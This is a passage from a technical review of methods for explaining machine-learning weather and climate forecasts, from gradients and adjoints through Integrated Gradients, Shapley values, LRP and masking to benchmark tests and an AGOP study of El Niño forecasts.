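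Wessel and colleagues put the improvement in WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records at 23 to 26%. They obtained this range by resampling blocks of the 2022 data, so it reflects how much the result varies within 2022, but not how much it might change in a year with a strong El Niño or with heatwaves over other continents. Zhang and colleagues tested two years with different ocean conditions, but with deterministic models.

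A local record is not necessarily outside a global model's training data, because a temperature new to London may be ordinary in Madrid and the model has learned from both. In the cyclone experiment, the model applied what it had learned from one ocean to another, and it failed only when its training data contained no strong storms from any ocean. None of the probabilistic studies removed the strongest events from training and then tested for them, so WeatherNext 2 could still fail in the same way on heat without precedent anywhere. Wessel and colleagues make the same point and recommend the experiment.

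ECMWF has also since moved its physics-based ensemble to a finer grid, and the machine-learning models have newer versions. A national service would need decades to judge a model on its own records. In a stable climate, a place with 39 years of data would break the record for a given month about once in 40 years, though warming shortens the wait. The service therefore has to use evidence from elsewhere, but the models are not equally good everywhere. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw IFS's Brier score for heat records by over 30% in Asia, while GenCast improved on it by 1 or 2% in Australia.

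## How an explanation is computed

A weather model produces maps containing millions of numbers, and no method explains them all at once, so the user first picks a single number to explain, such as the forecast temperature at a grid point or the average over a box around London. This number is f(x), where x is the model's full input: each variable at each grid point and height, often for two recent times. The model explained in *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) has about 4.8 million inputs, even though its grid is fairly coarse.

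The choice of number affects the explanation. For example, if the number is the average temperature over a box, a front shifting north may warm one half of the box and cool the other, so the average hardly changes and the front looks unimportant.

Most methods then compute either sensitivity or attribution. Sensitivity is how much f would change if an input changed slightly. Attribution divides the difference between the forecast and a reference output among the inputs. Both are usually shown as maps with red and blue patches, so they are easy to confuse.

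### The gradient

The gradient is the list of rates of change ∂f/∂xᵢ, one for each input. If the rate for air temperature at one grid point over northern France is 0.02, warming the air by 1 °C at that point alone would raise the London forecast by about 0.02 °C.

Backpropagation computes these rates for all 4.8 million inputs in one backward pass, so the user doesn't have to change each input separately and rerun the model. A neural network is a long chain of simple operations with known derivatives. The software runs the forecast, stores the intermediate values, and then works backwards from f, multiplying by the derivative of each operation in turn. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's parameters. To explain a forecast, the user keeps the parameters fixed and continues the calculation back to the inputs. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) describes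 this for a model that forecasts directly from observations.

Explanations are harder to compute at long lead times. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps runs the network 40 times, and the backward calculation has to retrace every step, so the memory it needs grows with lead time. The explanation maps also get worse. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) reports that the gradients of weather networks are noisy, that small changes to the input shift their patterns on the map, and that these shifts accumulate from step to step.

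### The same calculation in physics-based models

Meteorologists computed such sensitivities long before they had neural networks, using what they call an adjoint model. Errico, in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, explains the idea with simple mathematics. For small changes, a forecast model behaves like a matrix M: a change δx in the starting state changes the forecast state y by M δx. The sensitivity of f to the starting state is then

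∂f/∂x = Mᵀ ∂f/∂y

where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. A forecast consists of many steps, M = Mₙ … M₂M₁, and transposing reverses their order, so the calculation runs from the forecast back to the start. This is the chain rule again. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that a network's gradient and an adjoint sensitivity are the same mathematical quantity. Forecast centres have used adjoints to find out which observations improved a forecast, and to trace a badly forecast snowstorm on the US East Coast back to its starting conditions.

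The main practical difference is that a physics-based adjoint takes more labour to build. *Atmospheric Predictability from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) calls coding one "tedious and expensive", partly because programmers must decide how to treat processes that switch on and off. *MITgcm-AD v2* (2024), which documents an adjoint for an ocean and atmosphere model, lists three reasons why an adjoint can differ from the full model's response: the response may not be linear, developers may have simplified awkward parts of the code, and the adjoint may contain errors. Automatic differentiation of a network largely removes the problems with the code, but a gradient still describes only the effect of small changes. Automatic differentiation also works for models that generate forecasts from noise. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) used it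 to cut the time for such an analysis from days or weeks on a supercomputer to minutes or hours on one graphics processor.

Researchers can compare a network's sensitivities with those from a physics-based adjoint. Baño-Medina and colleagues did this with 36-hour sensitivities for cyclone Xynthia, which struck western Europe in 2010. According to Higgs and colleagues, the network and the adjoint both traced the storm's strengthening to the same narrow filament of moist air, though the network's pattern was smoother. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) made the same kind of comparison for GraphCast. Higgs and colleagues summarise the later version of this work: GraphCast's derivatives were numerically exact, but they showed a false sensitivity where the researchers had made the change, lacked the expected structure upstream,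 and were about ten times too large for moisture.

GraphCast's maps faithfully represented a network that forecasts well but has learned some physically implausible responses. A forecaster who sees an odd gradient map therefore can't tell from the map alone whether the oddity comes from the explanation method or the model.

### One model, two correct answers

Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, show how sensitivity and attribution can differ, using a model with two inputs:

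f = x₁ − x₂, at the input (1, −1)

Let x₁ be the air pressure over the Azores and x₂ the pressure over Iceland, each measured as a departure from normal. The difference between them, f = x₁ − x₂, drives the westerly winds across the North Atlantic. Today pressure is one unit above normal over the Azores and one unit below normal over Iceland, so f = 2 and the westerlies are strong.

The gradient is (1, −1). Raising the pressure over the Azores would strengthen the wind, and raising it over Iceland would weaken it.

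The attribution uses normal pressure in both the Azores and Iceland, (0, 0), as its reference state. Each input's share is its departure from the reference multiplied by the forecast's rate of change with respect to that input. The share is 1 × 1 = 1 for the Azores and (−1) × (−1) = 1 for Iceland, so the attribution is (1, 1). The shares add up to 2, which is how far the forecast is above its reference value.

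Now treat (1, 1) as a direction and move the input along it by any amount δ:

f(1 + δ, −1 + δ) = (1 + δ) − (−1 + δ) = 2

The forecast doesn't change. Yet (1, 1) correctly explains why the wind is stronger than normal, since the two pressures contributed equally, while the gradient shows what would make it stronger still. A positive attribution over Iceland means that the low pressure there has already strengthened the wind, not that higher pressure there would strengthen it.

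A forecaster needs a sensitivity to assess the effect of an error in the analysis, and an attribution to explain an unusual forecast. Hui and colleagues argue that an attribution should also be a pattern that reproduces the forecast when added to the reference state. Their method, the average gradient outer product, is meant to produce such a pattern.

### Integrated Gradients

In the two-input model, the rates of change are the same at all input values. In a neural network they vary with the input, and the rate at today's input can be misleading. Suppose a model raises its forecast by 3 °C as an index of soil dryness goes from 0 to 1, and no further after that, because the soil has no water left to evaporate. If the index is 1.5 today, the gradient (the rate of change at that input) is zero, although dry soil has added 3 °C to the forecast.

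Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference state x′ to the actual input x:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With x′ = 0 in the soil example, the rate is 3 over the first two-thirds of the line and zero over the rest, so the average is 2. Multiplying by the distance, 1.5, gives the correct 3 °C.

The software picks m points along the line, computes the gradient at each, averages the results and multiplies by the distance. The attributions should add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so the user can check whether m was large enough. With four points, Lucatelli and colleagues recovered 96% of the difference in the median case among the forecasts with the largest errors. They recommend eight points where the hardware allows. Passing the check shows that the arithmetic is right, but the explanation can still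 mislead for other reasons.

Lucatelli and colleagues applied the method to Hurricane Laura, which hit Louisiana in August 2020, using the average climate as the reference state. Their model accurately forecast the air temperature about 750 m above one point inland, and nearly all the attribution for that forecast went to the same temperature field near that point six hours earlier. The model forecast the rainfall there badly, and the attribution for rainfall was spread over many inputs. Pressure patterns and temperatures higher up contributed most, while moisture and wind contributed little. Lucatelli and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the model may have inferred rain from the large-scale circulation instead of from the storm.

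### The choice of reference state

Every attribution depends on the reference state x′. Even for a simple weighted sum, f = Σ wᵢxᵢ, the share attributed to input i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which changes with x′. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) show how much this matters in *Carefully choose the baseline*. They trained a small network on climate simulations to take a map of one year's temperatures and estimate the global average temperature due to outside influences such as greenhouse gases, excluding natural swings such as El Niño. For one simulated map of 2022 the network gave 15.4 °C, and they explained this estimate against four reference states.

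| Reference state | Network's output for it | Difference to explain | Where the attribution is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
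| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The four attribution maps differ, but none of them is wrong. The Himalayas matter a great deal for why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but little for why the Earth is not at 0 °C. The tropics matter little for the first question and a great deal for the second. The simulated year 2025 had a strong El Niño pattern in the Pacific, but the attribution that used that year as its baseline did not highlight the pattern. This suggests that the network had learned to disregard El Niño, as intended.

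The explanation of a heat warning also depends on the baseline. If a model forecasts 39 °C for Wednesday, an attribution against a normal June day would show the whole hot air mass, while one against Monday's weather would show what had changed since Monday. An attribution against an ensemble member that reached only 35 °C would show where the two forecasts differed, perhaps in the position of a front. This last comparison may be the most useful to a forecaster deciding between an amber and a red warning.

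Researchers have chosen different references for weather models. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026), a tool for explaining Microsoft's Aurora model, uses a blurred copy of the day's weather. A heat dome 2,000 km across looks much the same after blurring, so it would receive little attribution, however much it mattered. *Global extreme heat forecasting using neural weather models* (Lopez-Gomez, McGovern and colleagues, 2022) uses a blend of every input's lowest and highest values, adjusted until the network forecast near-normal temperatures. Against this artificial reference, soil moisture more than 7 cm down became more important at longer lead times, as meteorologists would expect of something that changes slowly. The paper averages absolute attribution values, so its results don't show whether an input raised or lowered the forecast.

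Some methods have a fixed, implicit reference. Input × Gradient, which multiplies each input by the rate at which the model's output changes with that input, uses zero. That may be sensible if the developers have rescaled the inputs so that zero is the long-term average. For unscaled temperatures in degrees Celsius, zero is the freezing point of water. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that two methods can appear to disagree only because they use different references.

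### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a forecast, the players are the inputs. An input's share is the average amount by which the forecast changes when that input joins a set of others, taken over every possible set:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, S runs over all sets of inputs that leave out input i, and f(S) is the model's forecast when the inputs outside S are replaced with reference values.

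Suppose high pressure alone raises a forecast by 4 °C above normal, dry soil alone by 1 °C, and the two together by 8 °C. High pressure adds 4 °C if it is included first and 8 − 1 = 7 °C if it is included second, so its share is the average, 5.5 °C. Dry soil adds 1 °C or 4 °C, so its share is 2.5 °C. The shares add up to 8 °C, and the extra 3 °C that the two produce only together is split equally between them. A forecaster can't tell from the shares that there was a combined effect.

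The number of sets doubles with each input. Lucatelli and colleagues' model has 166 input fields, a field being one variable at one height and time. Treating each whole field as a single player would still take about 10⁵⁰ runs. SHAP, the usual family of methods based on Shapley values, therefore relies on approximations, apart from a fast exact version for models made of decision trees. GradientSHAP, the version that Hui and colleagues used, averages Integrated Gradients over n reference states z₁ … zₙ, for instance n past June days:

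φⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (xⱼ − zᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(zᵢ + r(x − zᵢ))/∂xⱼ dr

The method's shares add up to the difference between the forecast and the average of the n reference forecasts. In the two-pressure model, it also returns (1, 1), provided the reference states average to zero. Using 50 reference days with eight points each would take 400 forward and backward passes.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's value among the neurons that fed it. If R_k is the relevance of neuron k, and z_jk is what neuron j contributed to it, then neuron j receives

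R_j = Σ_k [ z_jk / (ε + Σ_j z_jk) ] × R_k

The small number ε prevents division by values close to zero. The procedure stops at the inputs, where the relevances add up approximately to the forecast.

Suppose two neurons contribute 3 and −1 to a third, whose value and relevance are both 2. With a negligible ε, the rule gives them relevances of 3 and −1. Another common rule, α1β0, counts only positive contributions and gives them 2 and 0. This suits a network that sorts pictures into classes, where the user wants the evidence for a class. In a temperature forecast, it leaves out whatever held the temperature down, which is often as important as what raised it. Higgs and colleagues show that choosing a rule amounts to choosing a reference state, and that in simple networks the basic rule gives nearly the same result as Input × Gradient.

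Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one forward and one backward pass, but the user has to choose and justify a propagation rule for each type of layer.

### Masking and permuting inputs

The remaining methods don't need access to the inside of the model. The analyst hides part of the input, runs the forecast again and records the change. To permute soil moisture, for example, the analyst replaces each day's value with that of another day chosen at random, then measures how much the errors grow over many forecasts. This shows how much the model relies on soil moisture in general, but it can't explain an individual forecast.

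For single forecasts, Koprolin and colleagues use random masks. Each mask M⁽ᵏ⁾ keeps some areas of one variable and blurs the others, and the model produces a forecast S⁽ᵏ⁾ for each. The score of grid cell i is the slope of the forecast against the cell's visibility:

Aᵢ = Σ_k (S⁽ᵏ⁾ − S̄)(Mᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − M̄ᵢ) / Σ_k (Mᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − M̄ᵢ)²

A bar marks an average over the masks. A positive score means the forecast tended to be higher when the cell was unmasked. The method needs many masks. When Koprolin and colleagues repeated it with different random masks, the average correlation between the two maps was only 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024.

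The passes through the network for one forecast step compare as follows:

| Method | Passes for one explanation |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 to 64 of each |
| GradientSHAP | the same, times the number of reference states |
| Random masking | 32 to 1,024 forward, for each variable |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ᵈ forward, for d inputs |

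A ten-day forecast from a model with six-hour steps takes 40 steps, so each figure is 40 times larger. Explaining such a forecast by masking five variables 1,024 times each would take about 200,000 passes. For longer forecasts, Koprolin and colleagues offer only the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

When there is enough computing power to run two explanation methods, agreement between them is modest evidence for the explanation. Koprolin and colleagues explained a forecast of humidity about 1,500 m above sea level over Zurich in July 2024. Integrated Gradients and masking highlighted similar areas near the city. For later forecast steps, which they explained only with Integrated Gradients, the attribution moved to western France and northern Spain, where the wind was coming from. They caution that a plausible map does not establish a physical mechanism.

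### Inputs that vary together

Weather variables are related to one another. Wind depends on pressure, and the temperature at one height limits what it can be at the next. Masking and most versions of SHAP don't account for these relationships, because they change some inputs and keep the rest fixed.

Suppose that in a heatwave the air is 31 °C at a height of about 750 m and 24 °C at 1,500 m, where the June averages are 15 °C and 10 °C. To measure the effect of the upper temperature, a method sets it to its average and leaves the lower one unchanged. The model then receives air that cools by 21 °C over 750 m. Dry air that cools by more than about 7 °C over that distance overturns, so the atmosphere could not hold this state for long enough to appear on a weather map. The training data contained nothing like it, so the model's output may be arbitrary, but the method still reports the change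 in output as the importance of the upper temperature. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper for ECMWF, lists such unrealistic inputs among the main obstacles to explaining large weather models, along with the computation required.

Part of the problem lies in the model, so better explanation methods can't remove all of it. Take two neighbouring grid points whose temperature anomalies are always equal, x₁ = x₂. The models f = x₁ and f = 10x₁ − 9x₂ then make identical forecasts for all real weather, so forecast verification can't distinguish them. Their gradients, however, are (1, 0) and (10, −9). If both points are 3 °C above normal and a method resets x₂ to normal, the first model still gives 3 but the second gives 30. Both explanations are faithful to their models, but they describe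 how the models respond to weather that never happens.

Integrated Gradients is less prone to this problem because it moves all the inputs together from the reference to the actual state, so the temperatures at the two heights stay roughly consistent. Its intermediate states can still be unrealistic. For example, the state halfway between the average climate and a hurricane is a faint hurricane on a smooth average map, which is not how weak storms look.

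The usual remedy is to treat inputs that vary together as one. GeoXplain's masks cover the whole depth of the atmosphere, which prevents the impossible temperature profile described above, but they still blur temperature while leaving humidity sharp. Another option is to drop one input from each closely correlated pair before training, which is practical with twenty inputs but not with millions. Grouping also requires another choice, which is how to form the groups. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* tested different ways of grouping grid cells on FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, and found that the explanations depended heavily on the grouping. It recommends comparing several groupings, since agreement and disagreement between them can show whether the model relies on small or large features.

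Experiments with artificial data, such as those in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* by Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, suggest that correlated features significantly affect explanations. According to Higgs and colleagues, nobody has yet measured the size of this effect in a realistic model of the Earth system.

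## How explanations are tested against known answers

Researchers mostly judge an explanation map by whether it makes physical sense. If the map for a London heatwave highlights hot ground in France, a meteorologist will tend to accept it. But the meteorologist is judging the map by what they already know about heatwaves, and the network may have relied on something else. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, illustrate this with a network that recognises cats. A map that highlights the ears looks right to a person, but it doesn't prove that the network used them.

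Plausibility is also little help in choosing between two maps that disagree. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and a version of SHAP to the same network and the same simulated temperature map for 2068. In parts of the North Atlantic, one method showed the temperatures supporting the network's answer, while the other showed them counting against it. A researcher who saw only one of the maps could probably have found a physical explanation for it.

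### Randomizing the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, introduced a minimal test. Everything a network has learned is in its parameters, so replacing them with random numbers should change the explanation. The researchers randomize all the parameters, or one layer at a time, and recompute the saliency map. For a weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so randomizing the weights changes it. A companion test shuffles the outcomes before training. With weather data, this pairs each day's weather map with some other day's temperature, leaving no real relationship for the network to learn.

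Some popular methods fail these tests. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produces maps that depend on neither the model's parameters nor its training data. A map can look sensible even when it doesn't reflect what the network learned. Input × Gradient, for example, would tend to give large values over a heat dome even for a random network, because the input is large there.

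The result also depends on the test data. When a picture shows one object on an empty background, a method has little else to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed these tests. A pass shows that a map depends on what the network learned, not that the map is correct.

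### Artificial data with a known explanation

To check correctness, Mamalakis and colleagues invented a climate. They generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies at 458 grid points, with the same correlations between places as in real monthly observations. Each map produced a response, such as rainfall in some region, through a function with one term per grid point:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

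Each term is a piecewise linear function that passes through zero, so warm and cold water at the same place can have effects of different strength. Because each term depends on only one grid point, its value is exactly that point's contribution relative to a sea at its normal temperature.

They trained a network on 900,000 of these cases. On the other 100,000, the network explained more than 99% of the variation in the response, compared with 65% for a linear regression. They then produced an explanation map for each forecast and calculated its correlation with the true contributions.

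In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) tested explanations of a convolutional network against a known answer. This type of network scans an image with small filters and suits features such as fronts and clouds. It had to decide whether circular or square frames covered more pixels in an image. Every pixel in a square counts equally toward the answer "squares", and every pixel in a circle counts equally against it. The network was right more than 99% of the time.

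| Method | Correlation with the truth, sea temperatures | Correlation with the truth, circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, basic rule | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, α1β0 rule | about 0.6 in one example, ignoring signs | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP, composite of the two rules | – | 0.8–0.9 |
| Deep SHAP | – | 0.5–0.6 |
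| Gradient | about 0 | – |

The gradient's result of zero is expected, because the gradient measures sensitivity and the known answer here is an attribution. The α1β0 rule is more worrying because, in one example, it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the response when the Atlantic was lowering it.

The correlation of 0.8 combines the errors of the explanation method with those of the model. When Mamalakis and colleagues applied Input × Gradient to the linear regression, the correlation fell to about 0.55 because the regression approximated F poorly. Even a network with 99% accuracy may weight neighbouring grid points differently from F, because their temperatures rise and fall together. The correlation of 0.8 may therefore understate how well the methods explain the network itself.

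In the convolutional network, gradients become noisier with each added layer, which adds noise to the explanations from every method that uses them. The composite rule did best because it uses the smoother α1β0 rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule, which keeps track of signs, in the final ones.

The researchers also subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that all its outputs stayed the same. This is like switching a temperature field from Celsius to kelvin. The frames' pixels were now 0, and Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and most versions of LRP gave them no credit, highlighting only their outlines. For Integrated Gradients, the error came from the reference state, which should have shifted to −1 with the data.

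They then tested the methods on a real task, counting atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of water vapour) in snapshots from climate simulations. The network was almost twice as deep and was right 62% of the time. Its gradient, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients maps were too noisy to read. The composite rule and Deep SHAP highlighted winds near the two rivers that experts had marked. This is encouraging, but the correct explanation isn't known for this task, so the maps can again be judged only on whether they look plausible.

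Both benchmarks have a known answer because the contributions add up. In real weather they often don't, as with the high pressure and dry soil in the Shapley example, and how to split a joint effect is a matter of convention. Higgs and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients and SHAP are certain to agree only when the model is additive. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore necessary for trusting a method but not sufficient, because the forecaster's problem is harder.

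### Known answers from physical equations

Higgs and colleagues avoided additivity by starting from a system with known physics, the three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified description of a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)
dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − βz

The products xz and xy make the variables interact. The solution circles in one of two lobes, like the wings of a butterfly, and crosses to the other at irregular intervals. The researchers trained a network that forecast the state a short time ahead almost perfectly. They also used the equations to derive how the true future state responds to small changes in the current state. They then put these physical rates of change, instead of the network's, into the formulas for the gradient, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients. This gave one physical reference for each family of methods.

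For all methods except the α1β0 rule, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for the method's own family, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with another family's reference. A sound explanation can therefore look wrong when a researcher judges it against the reference for a different family.

The network's forecasts were excellent inside the lobes, where small errors hardly grow, but its explanations there matched the physics poorly. The explanations matched best in the corridor between the lobes, where errors grow quickly and the forecasts were worse. Where errors stay small, a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong responses, because they add little to the forecast error. If the same holds for weather models, a good record in settled weather is weak evidence that a model has learned how the atmosphere responds to a change.

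### Five properties of a good explanation

For most trained networks, nobody can derive a reference explanation to test against. Bommer and colleagues doubt that a single true explanation exists, and instead measured five properties that a good explanation should have. They used networks that identify the decade from a global map of one year's simulated temperatures.

| Property | What the test does | A good explanation |
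|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adds slight noise to the input and explains it again | Hardly changes |
| Faithfulness | Overwrites the grid cells with the highest attribution | Picks cells whose loss changes the network's answer |
| Randomization | Disturbs the parameters, or explains a decade the network did not choose | Changes a lot |
| Complexity | Measures how concentrated the map is | Has a few strong features |
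| Localization | Checks how many top cells fall in a region chosen beforehand, here the North Atlantic | Has most of them there |

To put the tests on one scale, they borrowed the skill score from forecast verification:

S = (q − q_random) / (q_perfect − q_random)

Here q is the method's result, and q_random is the result for a map of random numbers. A score of 0 means the method does no better than the random map, and a score of 1 is perfect.

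With the simpler, fully connected network, all methods scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on robustness, so it hardly distinguished them. Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient and the basic LRP rule were the most faithful, with scores of up to about 0.6. The gradient and related methods were less faithful but scored better in tests that disturbed the network's parameters. This main trade-off also held for the convolutional network, but the results for robustness, complexity and localization depended on the type of network. Bommer and colleagues would explain their simpler network with the basic LRP rule and add a gradient-based method to reveal other aspects of its decision.

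These scores have limitations. The faithfulness test overwrites cells and measures the change in the output. This is close to the definition of attribution, so the test puts sensitivity methods at a disadvantage. The localization test assumes that the researcher already knows which regions the network should use. Every method scored low on it, possibly because the network had learned to use other regions. A random map is a weak baseline, and a high robustness score can be misleading, since an explanation that gave the same map for every forecast would score 1.

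Higgs and colleagues add that, in weather forecasting, robustness tests can penalize an explanation method for behaving correctly. If a front may or may not reach London, a small change in the input should change both the forecast and its explanation. They also suggest that faithfulness tests should change whole physical features, such as a low-pressure system with its winds.

A ranking from one test shouldn't decide the choice of method. The composite LRP rule, for example, came closest to the known answers in the test with circles and squares, but with Bommer and colleagues' convolutional network it was the most robust and less faithful than the basic rule.

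### An extreme El Niño, ten months ahead

Hui and colleagues tested explanations inside a physical model, where they could also act on the explanations. They simulated 12,000 years of El Niño, a warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and shifts rainfall around the world. They used the Zebiak–Cane model, which has a single-layer atmosphere and a warm upper ocean above motionless deep water. The networks received 2,162 numbers, made up of the time of year and, on a coarse grid, the surface temperature, the currents and the depth of the thermocline (the boundary between warm and cold water). From these they forecast the average surface temperature anomaly in the eastern equatorial Pacific. After training on 10,000 years of data, three types of network each explained over 95% of the variation in this anomaly ten months ahead.

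The researchers' own method starts from the gradient at every state in the training data, z₁ … zₙ. It multiplies each gradient by itself to form a square table, and averages the tables:

M = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇f(zⱼ) ∇f(zⱼ)ᵀ

This is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). It records which combinations of inputs the forecast generally responds to. Averaging the gradients themselves would let positive and negative ones cancel. To explain one forecast, the method multiplies the input's departure from the average state μ by the square root of M, and scales the result to length one:

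e = M^½ (x − μ) / ‖M^½ (x − μ)‖

In effect, the explanation keeps the parts of today's anomaly that the network usually responds to and fades out the rest. In the two-pressure model of the westerly winds, f = x₁ − x₂, the gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, so M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For today's input, (1, −1), the explanation therefore points in the same direction as the gradient. Integrated Gradients gave (1, 1) for the same input.

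Hui and colleagues then scored four methods on four criteria. Each score is at best 1.

- Sensitivity is how much the forecast changes when the input moves slightly along the explanation, as a share of the largest change possible for a step of that size.
- Attribution is how well the explanation reproduces the forecast. The test takes only the part of today's anomaly that lies along e, adds it to the average state, and runs the network. With α = e·(x − μ), the ratio is R = [f(μ + αe) − f(μ)] / [f(x) − f(μ)]. The score is R, or 1/R if the pattern overshoots.
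- Robustness is the average overlap between the explanation and those for the most similar 1% of training states.
- Coherence is the smoothness of the pattern from one grid point to the next. A uniform field scores 1 and a checkerboard −1.

In the two-pressure model, the pattern (1, −1) has an attribution score of 1, and the pattern (1, 1) has a score of 0 because today's anomaly has no component along it.

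The scores below are for the convolutional network's ten-month-ahead forecast of the most extreme El Niño in the 1,000 test years, a warming of 4.45 °C.

| Method | Sensitivity | Attribution | Robustness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.37 | 0.0015 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.035 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

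An attribution score of 0.035 means that the pattern's effect on the forecast was wrong by a factor of nearly 30. The shares from Integrated Gradients still add up as they should, but its map isn't a weather pattern that would produce the forecast, although many people would read it as one. The convolutional network was the worst case for Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. On a transformer, a different type of network, they scored 0.67 and 0.60, against 0.95 for AGOP.

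Some of AGOP's advantage is built into the method and the scores. AGOP uses the same table M for every forecast, so similar inputs nearly always get similar explanations, which makes it robust almost automatically. But if the network behaved unusually for one input, the explanation would hardly show it. The coherence score is also higher for smooth explanations, which suit slow changes in the Pacific better than they would suit a sharp weather front.

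At a lead time of one month, all four methods scored at least 0.94 on robustness and 0.85 on coherence. At twelve months, the three standard methods scored between 0.38 and 0.55 on both measures, while AGOP scored 0.80 on robustness and 0.72 on coherence. These scores are averages over five separately trained networks, but all for the same event. For seasonal forecasts, the standard methods were least dependable at the lead times where forecasters have the least other evidence.

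For forecasts ten months ahead, the AGOP explanation showed a deep thermocline along the equator and a shallow one in the south-eastern Pacific. The equatorial part agrees with an established theory in which warm water builds up below the surface before an El Niño. The south-eastern part goes beyond the simplest form of that theory and may be peculiar to the Zebiak–Cane model. The network responded strongly to ocean currents, which made up more than half of the explanation but bore little resemblance to the average currents before strong El Niño events.

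#### Steering the physical model

Sensitivity and attribution scores describe the network, so to find out whether the pattern also mattered in the simulated ocean, Hui and colleagues changed the state of the Zebiak–Cane model nine times over three months. They chose the smallest changes, relative to the model's usual variations, that would bring the pattern to a target strength. Then they let the model run freely for ten months.

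The researchers weakened the pattern in the starting states that led to the extreme events, and the El Niño shrank and eventually reversed. Strengthening the pattern by up to 30% added little. They also took ten ordinary starting states and raised the pattern to its strength before the record event. Nine of the ten runs ended between 4.33 and 4.59 °C, and the tenth ended at 3.16 °C. For La Niña, the cold counterpart, nine runs ended between −1.86 and −1.46 °C, short of the −2.14 °C target. The researchers excluded the tenth because the search for suitable changes failed.

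This is much stronger evidence than a plausible map, because the researchers intervened and the predicted event followed. But the search favours changes that tend to occur together in the simulation, so it probably also changed whatever usually accompanies the pattern, and the result can't be attributed to the highlighted features alone. Hui and colleagues also steered the model with an average of the states that preceded the strongest events, which requires no network. AGOP produced the most warming for El Niño, but for La Niña that average and the plain gradient cooled the ocean about as much as AGOP did.

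The real Pacific is a harder case than the Zebiak–Cane model, which covers only the tropical Pacific and so excludes disturbances to El Niño from other oceans. Forecasters also do not have 10,000 years of observations to train on. The scores come from one event, chosen because it was extreme, so the methods might rank differently in an ordinary year. The size of M is another obstacle, since it would have about 23 trillion entries for the weather model with 4.8 million inputs. Hui and colleagues propose approximations but did not test them at that scale.

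### What attributions provably cannot show

The low attribution scores of Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP are in line with an older mathematical result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that, like Integrated Gradients and SHAP, are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference being explained, and linear if each input's share in an additive model depends only on that input's own term.

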